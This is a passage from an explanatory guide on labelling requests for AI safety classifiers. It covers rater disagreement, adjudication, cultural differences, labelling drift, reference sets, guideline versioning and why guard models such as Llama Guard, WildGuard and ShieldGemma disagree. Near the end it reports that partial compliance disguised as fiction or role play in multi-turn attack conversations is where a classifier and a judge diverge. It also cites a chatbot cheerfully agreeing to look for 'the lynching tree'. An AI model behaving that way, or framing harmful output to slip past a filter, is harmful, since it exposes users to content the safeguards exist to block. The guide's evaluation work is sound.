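The method is less suited to borderline requests. It gives each rater one error rate for all harmful requests and one for all acceptable ones, and most of the evidence for those rates comes from clear cases. Ana may be excellent at spotting stolen passwords but no better than anyone else at judging training material. The method also estimates each rater's reliability from their agreement with the other raters. If Ana is the only rater who has heard of simulated phishing, and the others all make the same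 mistake about it, her correct labels lower her estimated reliability. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that many raters can make the same error on a difficult item. If the raters differ over values, the method counts the minority's labels as errors, because it assumes that each request has one true label.

### Choosing which requests get a second opinion

Most teams can't have a panel review every request. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built *Venire*, a system for Reddit that picks the cases most worth a panel's time. On Reddit, a single moderator usually decides each case. Venire uses past decisions to predict how every moderator on the team would vote on a comment, and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. Moderators can also start a panel themselves.

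The researchers simulated this on two datasets. One person's label, picked at random, was the first decision. If the case went to a panel, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of everyone who had labelled the comment.

| | Toxicity dataset | Reddit rule against rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used to train the model | About 80,000, with five labels each | 3,280, with one label each |
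| Share of cases sent to panels to roughly match a panel on every case | Just over 30% | About 60% |

The second dataset is closer to what a real team would have, so 60% is probably the better guide. That is still a lot of extra work, although panels chosen this way did better than random ones.

Koshy and colleagues got the best results by adding voters to cases where the first label differed from the predicted majority. They also tried choosing the cases with the most predicted disagreement, but this did not seem to improve consistency on the toxicity dataset. When opinion divides almost evenly, extra voters are nearly as likely to come from the minority as from the majority, as the bottom rows of the voting table show.

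These two ways of choosing suit different problems. If Ben flags a request that nine in ten of his colleagues would pass, he has probably made a mistake, and a second opinion will usually fix it. If the model predicts an even split, a panel won't settle much, and the request should go to whoever writes the guideline. Three of the eight moderators interviewed for the project expected that exposing hidden disagreements would lead to rule changes.

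Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments. All started panels when they were unsure, and most also considered starting one when the predictions contradicted their view. Two tried to decide before looking at the predictions, which helps to keep a panel's votes independent. However, one interviewee, who moderates a pregnancy support forum, said that building consensus is "not always worth the bang for the buck".

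Disguised prompts to AI systems are also good candidates for a second opinion. Adversarial prompts are often written to hide a harmful purpose, and when Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel an existing dataset, the label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of them, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

### Asking one person to decide

In *adjudication*, one person settles the dispute. This is faster than a panel, and an adjudicator who writes down the reason creates a precedent for similar requests. However, the labels depend on who the adjudicator is.

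For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) collected 525 responses from three language models to prompts about disability. One prompt asked how a blind person can cook an egg, and a model suggested touching the hot pan. Four people with experience of disability labelled the responses as harmful or safe, with two people labelling each response. Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.31, and the two labels differed on 143 responses. A fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems for harm but not of living with a disability, decided those 143 and labelled 57 of them harmful.

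| How the disputed responses count | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| All safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| As the adjudicator decided | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| All harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The paper reports that adjudication raised the harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. The rate rose because the first figure leaves out the disputed responses, which were more likely to be harmful than the rest. The adjudicator passed 60% of the disputed responses, so the increase doesn't mean that the adjudicator was strict. More importantly, a different adjudicator could have produced any rate between 12.8% and 40% with the same responses and the same four raters.

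Kim and colleagues think a different adjudicator would have decided differently. They report that their adjudicator, the fifth rater, flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own disability matched the subject. They recommend using several adjudicators in future, which would at least show how often adjudicators disagree. The choice of adjudicator mattered less for comparing the three models, which ranked in the same order whether or not the disputed responses were included.

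They also argue that a vague guideline wasn't the cause of the disagreement, because raters with the same instructions agreed well on physical harm and stereotyping but poorly on pity (a kappa of 0.09) and on ignoring someone's disability (0.18). This is only partly convincing, because a guideline can be precise about physical danger and vague about pity. Adding rulings on a few borderline cases of pity would have tested the claim.

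Seniority is one basis for choosing an adjudicator. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of conflicting decisions by Reddit moderators and found that the moderator who reversed a decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one they overruled. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it could also mean that newer moderators hesitate to overrule longer-serving ones. The study treats the last decision in each pair as correct, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

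The same study gives little reason to rely on a language model as an adjudicator. The researchers gave six models a balanced sample of cases along with each community's rules. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without a dispute and 0.51 on cases that people had disputed among themselves, where guessing would score about 0.5. Much stronger models now exist, but they would face the same difficulty, since they would have to predict which of two moderators happened to act last.

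### Is disagreement an error or information?

All of these methods produce one label and discard the rest. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) divides research on disagreement into attempts to resolve it, by voting, weighting or dropping disputed items, and attempts to learn from it.

The case for resolving a disagreement between raters is strong when a guideline has an answer, because preserving a rater's mistake has no benefit. People who write to an assistant also need to know what it will do. Koshy and colleagues point out that users feel singled out when moderators remove their post and leave similar ones up.

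The case for keeping disagreement in the data goes back at least to *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), in which crowd workers labelled medical sentences. One sentence was about people using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Workers disagreed about whether it meant that antibiotics treat typhus or prevent it, because the wording didn't clearly support either. They agreed on plain sentences, so disagreement was a useful measure of how clear a sentence was, and a majority vote would have discarded it. Aroyo and Welty also argue that making guidelines more and more detailed removes disagreement without improving quality, because it forces people into choices they may not believe are right.

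Aroyo and Welty's objection is a fair warning about agreement scores, since a team can raise them with any precise rule, even a bad one. It applies less to guidelines for harmful requests. They wanted to know what a sentence means to readers, which no guideline can decide, whereas whether an assistant writes phishing emails for security trainers is a policy choice for the company.

A team that keeps disagreement in its data can still discard some labels. Aroyo and Welty set aside the unclear sentences, then looked for workers who still disagreed with both the crowd as a whole and every other worker. Someone who disagrees with most people but consistently agrees with a few may belong to a group with a different view, while someone who agrees with nobody is probably not paying attention.

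### Differences between groups and countries

If raters from different groups tend to label differently, the make-up of the panel affects the label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this in *DICES Dataset*, using the 350 chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later reanalysed. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, and everyone rated every conversation. They then removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

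*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the remaining 104 raters with the company's safety experts. The raters' majority and the expert label differed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts had chosen "unsafe" and the raters "safe". In one, a user talked about setting off fireworks for the Fourth of July, and the experts marked the conversation unsafe under a rule about discussing regulated goods that few outsiders would guess existed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two groups have different expertise, since the experts know the policy and the raters know from experience what hurts people.

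In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Among Black raters, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. At those rates, a panel of three Black raters would flag the conversation by majority vote about 80% of the time, and a panel of three White raters about 41% of the time. This example is unusually stark. Each group had only about 20 to 25 people, and across the whole dataset the groups differed little in how closely they matched the experts.

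Differences between countries look larger, but they are harder to interpret. In *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025), three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short dialogues that already had safety labels, mostly from Western sources.

| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, all dialogues | 501 | 959 |
| Unsafe, medical and other professional advice | 36% | 81% |
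| Unsafe, biased opinions | 44% | 99% |

Under the new labels, a three-to-three tie counts as unsafe, which inflates the unsafe total. But a majority in both countries chose "unsafe" for 795 dialogues, so the gap would remain large however ties were counted. Of the dialogues whose label changed, 475 went from safe to unsafe and only 17 from unsafe to safe.

Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to culture. For example, the new raters often marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had not objected to a user's swearing, and the researchers suggest that some cultures value confronting bad behaviour more than tactfully ignoring it. There are other possible explanations. The guideline made it unsafe to agree with a toxic message, and the new raters may have read silence as agreement. One boundary ruling could settle that question. Classifiers, rather than people, had produced most of the original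 labels on professional advice. The three Nigerian raters also agreed with each other only slightly (a kappa of 0.19), so they can hardly represent a national view. A fairer test would also give the same instructions to new Western raters.

### When the answer has to be yes or no

Some researchers want to stop treating a single label as the truth. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025, call the pursuit of agreement a "consensus trap". A filter still needs a yes-or-no decision, but keeping the raters' differing labels can change who makes it and how.

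A team can train a classifier on the spread of raters' labels, so that a request six raters in ten would flag has a target of 0.6 instead of "harmful". *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that two cyberbullying models with the same accuracy on majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the spread. On a dataset that recorded raters' gender, a model that predicted the spread matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels. The gap between the two groups stayed the same, though, so the model captured the disagreement more accurately but didn't make the outcome fairer to either group.

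Training on raters' disagreement doesn't make the hard cases easier to decide. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares models trained on majority labels, on the spread of labels, and on each rater's labels separately. None of them recovered the accuracy lost on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, though one did become suitably unsure about them. That is about as much as anyone could expect, since no model can reliably match a label that a second panel of raters might have reversed.

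A classifier's uncertainty is still useful when it matches how much raters disagree, because a team can base rules on it. The team might block requests for scam messages if more than half of raters would flag them, block requests about weapons if a fifth would, or send uncertain requests to a person. If the classifier gives the training email 0.6, a cut-off of one half will block it every time, whereas a majority vote by panels of three would block it about 65% of the time. Four in ten raters would still object to blocking it, but the team could defend the cut-off it chose more easily than a decision that depended on which raters were picked.

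For this to work, the team has to store every rater's label, not only the winning one, as Plank urges dataset makers to do. It can then apply a new cut-off without relabelling anything, or discover that every rater who allowed the training email had worked in security. Publishing these records can reveal a great deal about the raters, which is why Kim and colleagues are withholding their individual labels.

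## Keeping labels steady over time and across labelling rounds

*Drift* is a change over time in how people label the same request, without anyone having decided to change the rule. Raters might pass the training email in January and flag it in June, even though the guideline's wording hasn't changed. Drift is easy to miss because raters who all shift in the same direction still agree with each other.

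### When harmful cases become rare

One cause of drift is a change in the other cases that raters see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated this in seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the one closest to labelling requests, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for studies on people. The researchers had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ethical proposal, volunteers would list the cities they most wanted to visit. In one ambiguous proposal, they would be given a plant that causes itching and told that it relieves itching.

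For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%. The first group rejected ambiguous proposals as often in its last 48 decisions as in its first 48, but the second group rejected more of them by the end, even though those proposals were no worse than before. Levari and colleagues call this effect *prevalence-induced concept change*.

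They tested whether people could resist it in a simpler task. Students looked at dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to call some purple dots blue. The researchers then varied the experiment:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Students knew that blue dots would become less common | The shift still occurred |
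| The researchers asked them to give the same answer if a dot reappeared | The shift was somewhat larger than without the instruction |
| They gave the same instruction and offered $10 to the five most consistent students | The shift was about 30% smaller than with no instruction or payment |
| Blue dots became rare suddenly | The shift was about as large as with a gradual change |
| Blue dots became more common | The shift reversed, and students called fewer dots blue |

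Reminding raters to be consistent is therefore unlikely to prevent drift. Suppose raters spend a month on a collection of attack prompts, then move to ordinary traffic that a filter has already cleared of obvious scams. The training email is now one of the most alarming requests they see all day, and they may start flagging it.

Unlike raters labelling requests, the students in these experiments had no guideline, and Levari and colleagues point out that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. A rater who can check the training email against a boundary ruling has less room to shift their judgement.

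The effect may not appear in every kind of judgement either. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments that found it when people judged women's body sizes but not men's. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated one of the studies of women's bodies with 201 participants and found no significant shift. This test was weak because the participants saw very few pictures of bodies whose size is hard to judge.

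### Range-frequency theory

One explanation for the shift is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. In this theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by its rank, which is the share of cases that are milder:

judgement = *w* × position in the range + (1 − *w*) × rank

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. If the mildest case has severity *a* and the most extreme has severity *b*, a case with severity *x* has position (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

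Suppose that a rater gives position and rank equal weight (*w* = 0.5) and flags any request whose judgement reaches 0.6. The training email has a severity of 5. The label then depends on what else the rater has seen:

| Other requests | Position | Rank | Judgement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severities from 0 to 10, half of them below 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Acceptable |
| Severities from 0 to 10, 80% of them below 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Harmful |
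| As above, plus a few requests with severities up to 16 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.56 | Acceptable |

In the second row, harmful requests have become rarer, so the email ranks as more harmful than a larger share of what the rater sees. In the third row, a few much worse requests make the email look mild again.

Levari tested this prediction in a 2022 follow-up. According to Albrecht and Spektor, extending the range of the category that was becoming rare reduced or eliminated the shift. This supports the theory but doesn't rule out others that can also explain the original effect. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that range-frequency theory and a rival model could both predict the size and timing of the shift in colour judgements.

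The same work found that the mix of colours also changed people's judgements of how similar the colours were, even when they weren't sorting them into categories. If this happens with requests, a change in the mix could affect which precedents a rater considers similar to a new case.

Based on range-frequency theory, a team might keep labels steady by mixing clearly harmful requests into its raters' work. In the example, a few extremely severe requests are enough. Clearly harmful requests of a severity that raters already see would also help, by lowering the email's rank, but the team would need more of them. Adding 15 for every 100 ordinary requests would lower the judgement from 0.65 to just under 0.60, and restoring it to 0.50 would take 60 per 100. This use of clearly harmful requests is inferred from the theory and from experiments on simpler judgements, and has not been tested for request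 labelling.

### How feedback changes the direction

In many search jobs, people make the opposite mistake and miss targets more often when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which lowering the share of targets raised the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people get right-or-wrong feedback after each decision.

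Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this with 803 people, from beginners to doctors, who used an app to judge whether pictures of skin showed a cancer or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancer. With feedback, people were less ready to report cancer when it was rare, and missed more of it. Without feedback, they were slightly more ready to report it when it was rare, but the difference was not significant.

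Blocks with feedback also affected how people judged the next block. People were more reluctant to report cancer after a block with feedback and few cancers, whatever the mix in the new block, and more willing after one with feedback and many cancers. The effect was as strong in the second half of the new block as in the first, and a longer delay between blocks made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one.

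Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, their miss rate didn't reliably change, but they reported more Ts that weren't there. This over-reporting is less dependable than the effect with feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the tendency to miss rare targets but didn't reliably make people over-report them.

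Raters who label requests often get no feedback, so when harmful requests become rare, they are more likely to flag too much than too little. But giving them feedback on ordinary traffic could make them flag too little. Earlier experiments by Wolfe and others, described by Caruso and colleagues, suggest a compromise. The researchers inserted short blocks with feedback and many targets between long blocks with no feedback and few targets. People remained more willing to report targets in the long blocks that followed.

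A team could copy this by giving raters a weekly practice set in which about half the requests are harmful, and telling them the correct labels. For borderline requests, those labels would have to come from boundary rulings. Otherwise, the feedback would only teach raters one colleague's opinion.

One-sided feedback is riskier. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report cancer too readily. Similarly, raters who hear only about scams that got through might block more requests from security trainers.

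Models don't necessarily drift in the same direction as people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on labelled sequences in which one category became rare. When they tested it on a mix with few cases of that category, it missed 39% of them and mislabelled almost none of the common cases. A team therefore can't assume that a classifier's errors will match its raters' drift or cancel it out.

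### Labels made minutes or days apart

Labels might also shift during a long project for reasons other than changes in the mix. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, though most of this decline isn't visible in the overall figure of 0.76.

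The labelling software had recorded the time of every label, so the researchers could group tweets by the time between the first and last student's labels:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. They suggest that people who label at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret hard cases similarly.

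But the delay may not have caused the disagreement. Long delays were concentrated in the later batches, with an average gap of under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. By then, the end of the semester was approaching, and two of the students were giving the same label to longer runs of tweets, which can be a sign of inattention. Tired or busy students might have both spread out their work and labelled less carefully. The table combines all the batches, so it can't separate these explanations.

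The table also doesn't seem to show a steady drift. Kappa was the same for gaps of a few minutes as for gaps of several hours, and the largest drop came between labels made within a minute of each other and labels made slightly further apart. Students who stayed within a minute of each other on hundreds of tweets may have been working side by side. The software hid their labels from each other, but if they talked about the tweets, some of the near-perfect agreement would come from discussion. A fairer test would randomly choose which tweets the students label together and which they label days apart.

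The 48-hour limit is easy enough to try, but it wouldn't stop drift, because the standards of raters who work at the same time can still shift together. Nobody in the Setswana study relabelled the main batches, so its results can't show whether any of the students changed their own standards.

### Drift or learning?

A rater's labels can also change because the rater has improved. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark social influence techniques, such as pressure or flattery, in AI-written conversations. Each person labelled 30 conversations in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

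The second time, people worked faster and usually wrote more detailed answers. Experts in psychology and communication listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28. Parents, teachers and adolescents listed 2.51, barely more than their earlier 2.45. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as growing competence. This is plausible, but there was no answer key, and some people may have written more only because they had learned what interested the researchers.

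A team that tracks only overall averages can miss changes like these. The average number of techniques marked per conversation hardly moved, from 2.43 to 2.42, because the experts marked more (2.06 to 2.29) and the others marked fewer (2.68 to 2.51). Agreement between raters also barely changed, with an alpha of 0.32 before and 0.33 after.

A rater might learn during the project that companies send simulated phishing emails to train staff, and start to pass requests for them. The new labels are better than the old ones but inconsistent with them. The team should add what the rater learned to the guideline, so that everyone applies it, and then correct the old labels.

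### Choosing uncertain requests changes the mix

Teams often change the mix of requests on purpose in a new labelling round. They commonly ask raters to label the requests that are hardest for their current classifier, because it would learn little from more clear cases. Ferrao and colleagues built their dataset, AIMS, this way, using prompts that their models scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm. The original dataset marked 70% of these prompts as adversarial, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

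Range-frequency theory shows how this might affect labels. Suppose that requests in the first round are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in severity, and that position and rank count equally. Ana flags a request when her judgement reaches 0.6, and Ben flags one when his reaches 0.4. In the second round, they see only requests between 4 and 6:

| | Ana flags from | Ben flags from | Agreement on requests between 4 and 6 |
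|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all severities | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Round 2, only severities from 4 to 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 80% |

Ana has become stricter and Ben more lenient, because each still flags roughly the same share of whatever they see. Their agreement on borderline requests has risen from 0% to 80%, although neither has learned anything about phishing. If they return to ordinary traffic, they will disagree again. Real raters won't follow the formula this closely, especially if they have a guideline, but the example shows why agreement in a round of uncertain requests may not carry over to normal work.

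Mixing ordinary requests into the second round reduces the effect. If half the batch came from the full range, Ana would start flagging at 5.5 instead of 5.2. Keeping the same proportions of ordinary, clear and uncertain requests in every round should also make rounds easier to compare, because a retrained classifier will be uncertain about different requests each time.

AIMS also shows why a team should assign requests at random. Ferrao and colleagues divided the range from 0.35 to 0.65 into six equal slices and gave each rater one slice, though several people labelled some of the prompts. One rater therefore worked mainly on prompts that the models scored as fairly safe, and another on prompts they scored as fairly harmful. If raters judge each prompt against the others they see, the first may be too strict and the second too lenient. Giving everyone a random selection from the whole range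 would have avoided this.

The relabelling in AIMS changed 27.5% of the labels, but this doesn't measure drift, because the new raters weren't repeating their own earlier decisions and the paper refers to the original labellers as automated. The figure is also a poor guide to the rest of the original dataset, because the relabelled prompts were uncertain ones, where the old labels were most likely to be wrong. Agreement among the new raters was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55), so another group would probably have changed a somewhat different set of labels.

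It is also unclear how much the new labels helped. A classifier's F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811, but this could be due to chance, because the margins of error for two other models in the study were about ±0.012.

### Checking raters with hidden repeats

The most direct way to detect drift is to have raters relabel some requests they labelled earlier, without telling them which ones. *Within-rater agreement* is the share of these repeats that a rater labels the same way both times. A team can also calculate Cohen's kappa, treating the earlier and later labels as if they came from two people.

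The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose that two raters each see 100 borderline requests again after three months:

| | Same label | Acceptable → harmful | Harmful → acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 80 | 17 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both have a within-rater agreement of 80%. Ana's changes cancel out, so she is probably unsure about these requests and would benefit from a clearer ruling. Ben has become stricter. If his changes were random, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 400.

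The team should choose the repeats at random from each rater's earlier borderline requests. Choosing equal numbers that the rater labelled harmful and acceptable can make a steady rater appear to drift. Suppose that Carla is unsure about every borderline request and has a 30% chance of flagging each one as harmful. If the team repeats 50 that she flagged and 50 that she passed, she will change about 35 of the first group to acceptable and 15 of the second to harmful. She will seem much more lenient, although her standard hasn't changed. With 100 repeats chosen at random, she would make about 21 changes in each direction.

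The team also needs to know how often raters change their labels over a short period. If Ana changes 20% of her labels after a week and 20% after three months, the longer delay hasn't increased her rate of changes. If the figures are 8% and 20%, her standard has probably become less steady.

After a gap of several weeks, raters are less likely to remember their earlier answers, though they may still recognise an unusual request. Rewording the repeats would make them harder to recognise, but a rater might then react to the new wording. The team should also check its instructions for anything that would remove the repeats. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, told raters to mark a prompt for removal if it repeated an earlier one in their batch.

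### Keeping a fixed reference set

To compare a new rater with the people who worked on earlier rounds, the team needs a *reference set*, a fixed collection of requests that every rater labels in every round. Hidden repeats can't provide this comparison. The set might contain 100 borderline requests and 20 clear ones, each with the team's agreed label and the reason for it.

A reference set would have helped in the mental health study, where a new rater in the third round flagged far more items than the returning raters. If the new rater had also labelled items from the first two rounds, the researchers could have compared the rater's standard with the team's earlier one.

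Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend relabelling a small fixed set of requests at the start of each batch. Scattering the set through the batch should better catch the effects of a changing mix of requests, because raters at the start haven't yet seen the new ones. The team could compare labels on the fixed requests in the first and last quarters of the batch to see whether standards shifted during the batch.

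The reference set has to stay separate from the anchor examples and from any feedback raters receive. If raters learn the correct label for each reference request, they can keep giving that label while their judgement of similar requests changes. The team should also keep the set out of the classifier's training data so they can test the classifier on the same requests. When raters begin to recognise some of the requests, the team can replace a few at a time and have raters label both the old and new ones for one round.

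### Guideline versions and relabelling

A team also needs a record of the changes it makes deliberately. Every label should be stored with the rater, the date and the version of the guideline that the rater used. Each new version needs a date, the exact change in wording, the reason, and the types of request it affects. For phishing, the record might look like this:

| Version | In use from | Change | Old labels to review |
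|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 January | Defines harmful requests for fraudulent messages | None |
| 1.1 | 2 March | Realistic emails for staff training are acceptable unless something contradicts the stated purpose | All requests that mention training or simulated phishing |
| 1.2 | 18 May | Asking to get past spam filters counts as a contradiction | Training requests that mention filters or detection |

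Without the version numbers, someone who finds a training email labelled harmful on 20 February can't tell whether the rater made a mistake or correctly applied the old rule.

After a rule change, the old labels can prevent a classifier from learning the new rule. If a dataset contains 400 training emails that raters labelled harmful before March and 50 that they labelled acceptable afterwards, a classifier trained on it will probably keep blocking such emails. The team can remove the old examples or relabel them. Relabelling keeps more data but takes longer, and the raters shouldn't see the old labels while they work.

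The team can avoid relabelling everything by searching for affected requests by keyword and similarity, as moderators do when they update a case library, and then checking a random sample of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 old labels and the search finds 400 requests that the new rule might affect. Raters relabel all 400, then check 300 of the other 9,600 and find three whose labels should change. That is 1% of the sample, so the search probably missed about 96 requests, although the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 280. If the three have something in common, such as using "social engineering test" instead of "phishing", the team can search for that too.

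Some edits are meant only to clarify the guideline and shouldn't change any label that raters had assigned correctly. The team can check this by having raters label the reference set just before and just after the edit. If many labels change, the new wording has changed the rule.

### Was it the rule, the raters or the requests?

Suppose that raters flagged 4% of requests in January and 6% in June. The rule may have changed, the raters may have drifted, or users may have begun to send more harmful requests. The team can separate these causes by relabelling January's requests in June, once with the January guideline and once with the June guideline. With 5,000 requests from each month, it might find:

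| Requests from | Guideline | Labelled in | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 200 (4.0%) |
| January | January | June | 230 (4.6%) |
| January | June | June | 190 (3.8%) |
| June | June | June | 300 (6.0%) |

The first two rows differ only in when raters did the labelling, so drift added 0.6 percentage points. The second and third differ only in the guideline, so the rule change removed 0.8 points. The last two differ only in the requests, so the new requests added 2.2 points. Together, these account for the 2-point increase. A team that looked only at January's requests under each month's own guideline would have seen a fall from 4.0% to 3.8% and might have missed the drift.

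To check whether the drift could be chance, the team needs to count the labels that changed in each direction, as well as the totals. The net increase of 30 flagged requests might come from 45 that changed to harmful and 15 that changed to acceptable. Random changes would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a thousand. If 180 had changed to harmful and 150 to acceptable, the net increase would also be 30, but the main problem would be that raters can't apply the guideline reliably.

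This comparison has a weakness, because raters in June can't easily forget a rule they learned in March. Someone who knows that training emails are now acceptable may pass them even when working from the January guideline. It is safer to have everyone label the reference set in the last week of each guideline version and again in the first week of the next. Label changes within a version are then drift, and sudden changes between versions come mostly from the new rule.

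This also takes much less work than relabelling 5,000 requests twice. However, a reference set of borderline requests can't show how much each cause changed the overall flagging rate. To measure that, the team still needs a random sample of old traffic.

Other signs can help to tell the causes apart:

| Sign | Rule change | Drift | Change in requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on repeated requests while one guideline version is in use | Steady | Change | Steady |
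| When the flagging rate changes | When a new version takes effect | At any time, often gradually | When the new requests arrive |
| Which labels change | Those that the new ruling covers | Borderline ones of many types | None on old requests |
| Scores that an unchanged classifier gives to incoming requests | Steady | Steady | Often change |

The causes can also overlap. A new ruling that allows phishing emails for staff training might lead raters to pass fake invoices for testing an accounts department, even though the ruling doesn't mention them. This counts as drift because nobody decided to make the change, even though the ruling caused it. The team would notice it only if the reference set included requests that resemble the ones the ruling covers but fall outside it.

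When a team finds drift, it should ask the raters for their reasons before correcting them. If the raters have started to flag the training email because it now stands out among milder requests, the team can review the ruling with them, restore a more varied mix, and relabel the borderline requests from the affected period. If they have learned something the guideline's writer didn't know, the team should change the guideline and relabel the requests labelled before the drift.

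## Comparing decisions across classifiers and their versions

Even with a clear guideline and consistent raters, two classifiers can label the same request differently. For example, after a company retrains its filter or changes supplier, the new filter can refuse a security trainer's request for a training email that the old one accepted a week earlier.

### Why two classifiers disagree

Some classifiers look for different harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran three guard models on the same answers from five open language models. Llama Guard uses a list of hazards from the industry body MLCommons, which includes non-violent crimes such as fraud. WildGuard looks for privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. ShieldGemma has four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them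 names fraud. A phishing email could therefore count as harmful for Llama Guard and WildGuard but not for ShieldGemma. Kappas between pairs of these models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two models flagged it, but this rule tends to miss harms that only one model looks for.

To make the comparison fairer, *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a Polish guard model, had people judge each model's output against that model's own categories. On 3,000 prompts from Polish users, Bielik Guard wrongly flagged 0.63% and the smallest Llama Guard 3 model wrongly flagged 16.5%. Different categories can't explain that gap, which leaves language, training data and thresholds as possible explanations. The method measures how well each model applies its own categories, but not whether two models would treat a user's prompt the same way.

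Two classifiers for the same harm can also set different boundaries. In *MUSE* (2026), a GPT-based judge separated full from partial compliance with harmful requests. In a sample of 290 turns from longer attack conversations, 35% of answers complied fully and 69% complied at least partly. WildGuard flagged 59%, so its boundary fell between the judge's two. Most of the disputed answers were partial ones presented as fiction or role play. On 1,175 single exchanges, where such cases were presumably rarer, WildGuard and the judge agreed 98.3% of the time.

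Training labels also move the boundary, as the Qwen Team's strict and lenient classifiers show. Sometimes the difference comes from a filter outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet, they traced the systematic differences on biological topics mainly to an extra filter that Anthropic had added only to Opus. A team comparing two assistants should find out which filters run around each one before attributing differences to the models.

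Finally, models can apply one definition unevenly across groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn. All four models scored above 0.95 for balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences. Yet one model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about other groups. Its explanations for these labels tended to describe the sentence as personal dislike, while they described identical wording about another group as an attack on that group. Giving the models a written definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. It also made one model miss more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

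An answer can also be read in two ways. In one example from Oesterling and colleagues, a user asked about paying off a referee at a girls' football match, and the chatbot gave a price of $30 to $100, depending on the level of play and the number of officials. That could mean a bribe or an ordinary referee's fee.

### How two accurate versions can disagree

Suppose that two versions of a classifier each label 95% of 1,000 requests correctly, so each makes 50 mistakes. How often they disagree depends on whether they make the same ones:

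| Mistakes | Requests the versions label differently |
|---|---|
| Both versions get the same 50 wrong | 0 |
| Mistakes are independent | About 95 (9.5%) |
| No request is wrong under both | 100 (10%) |

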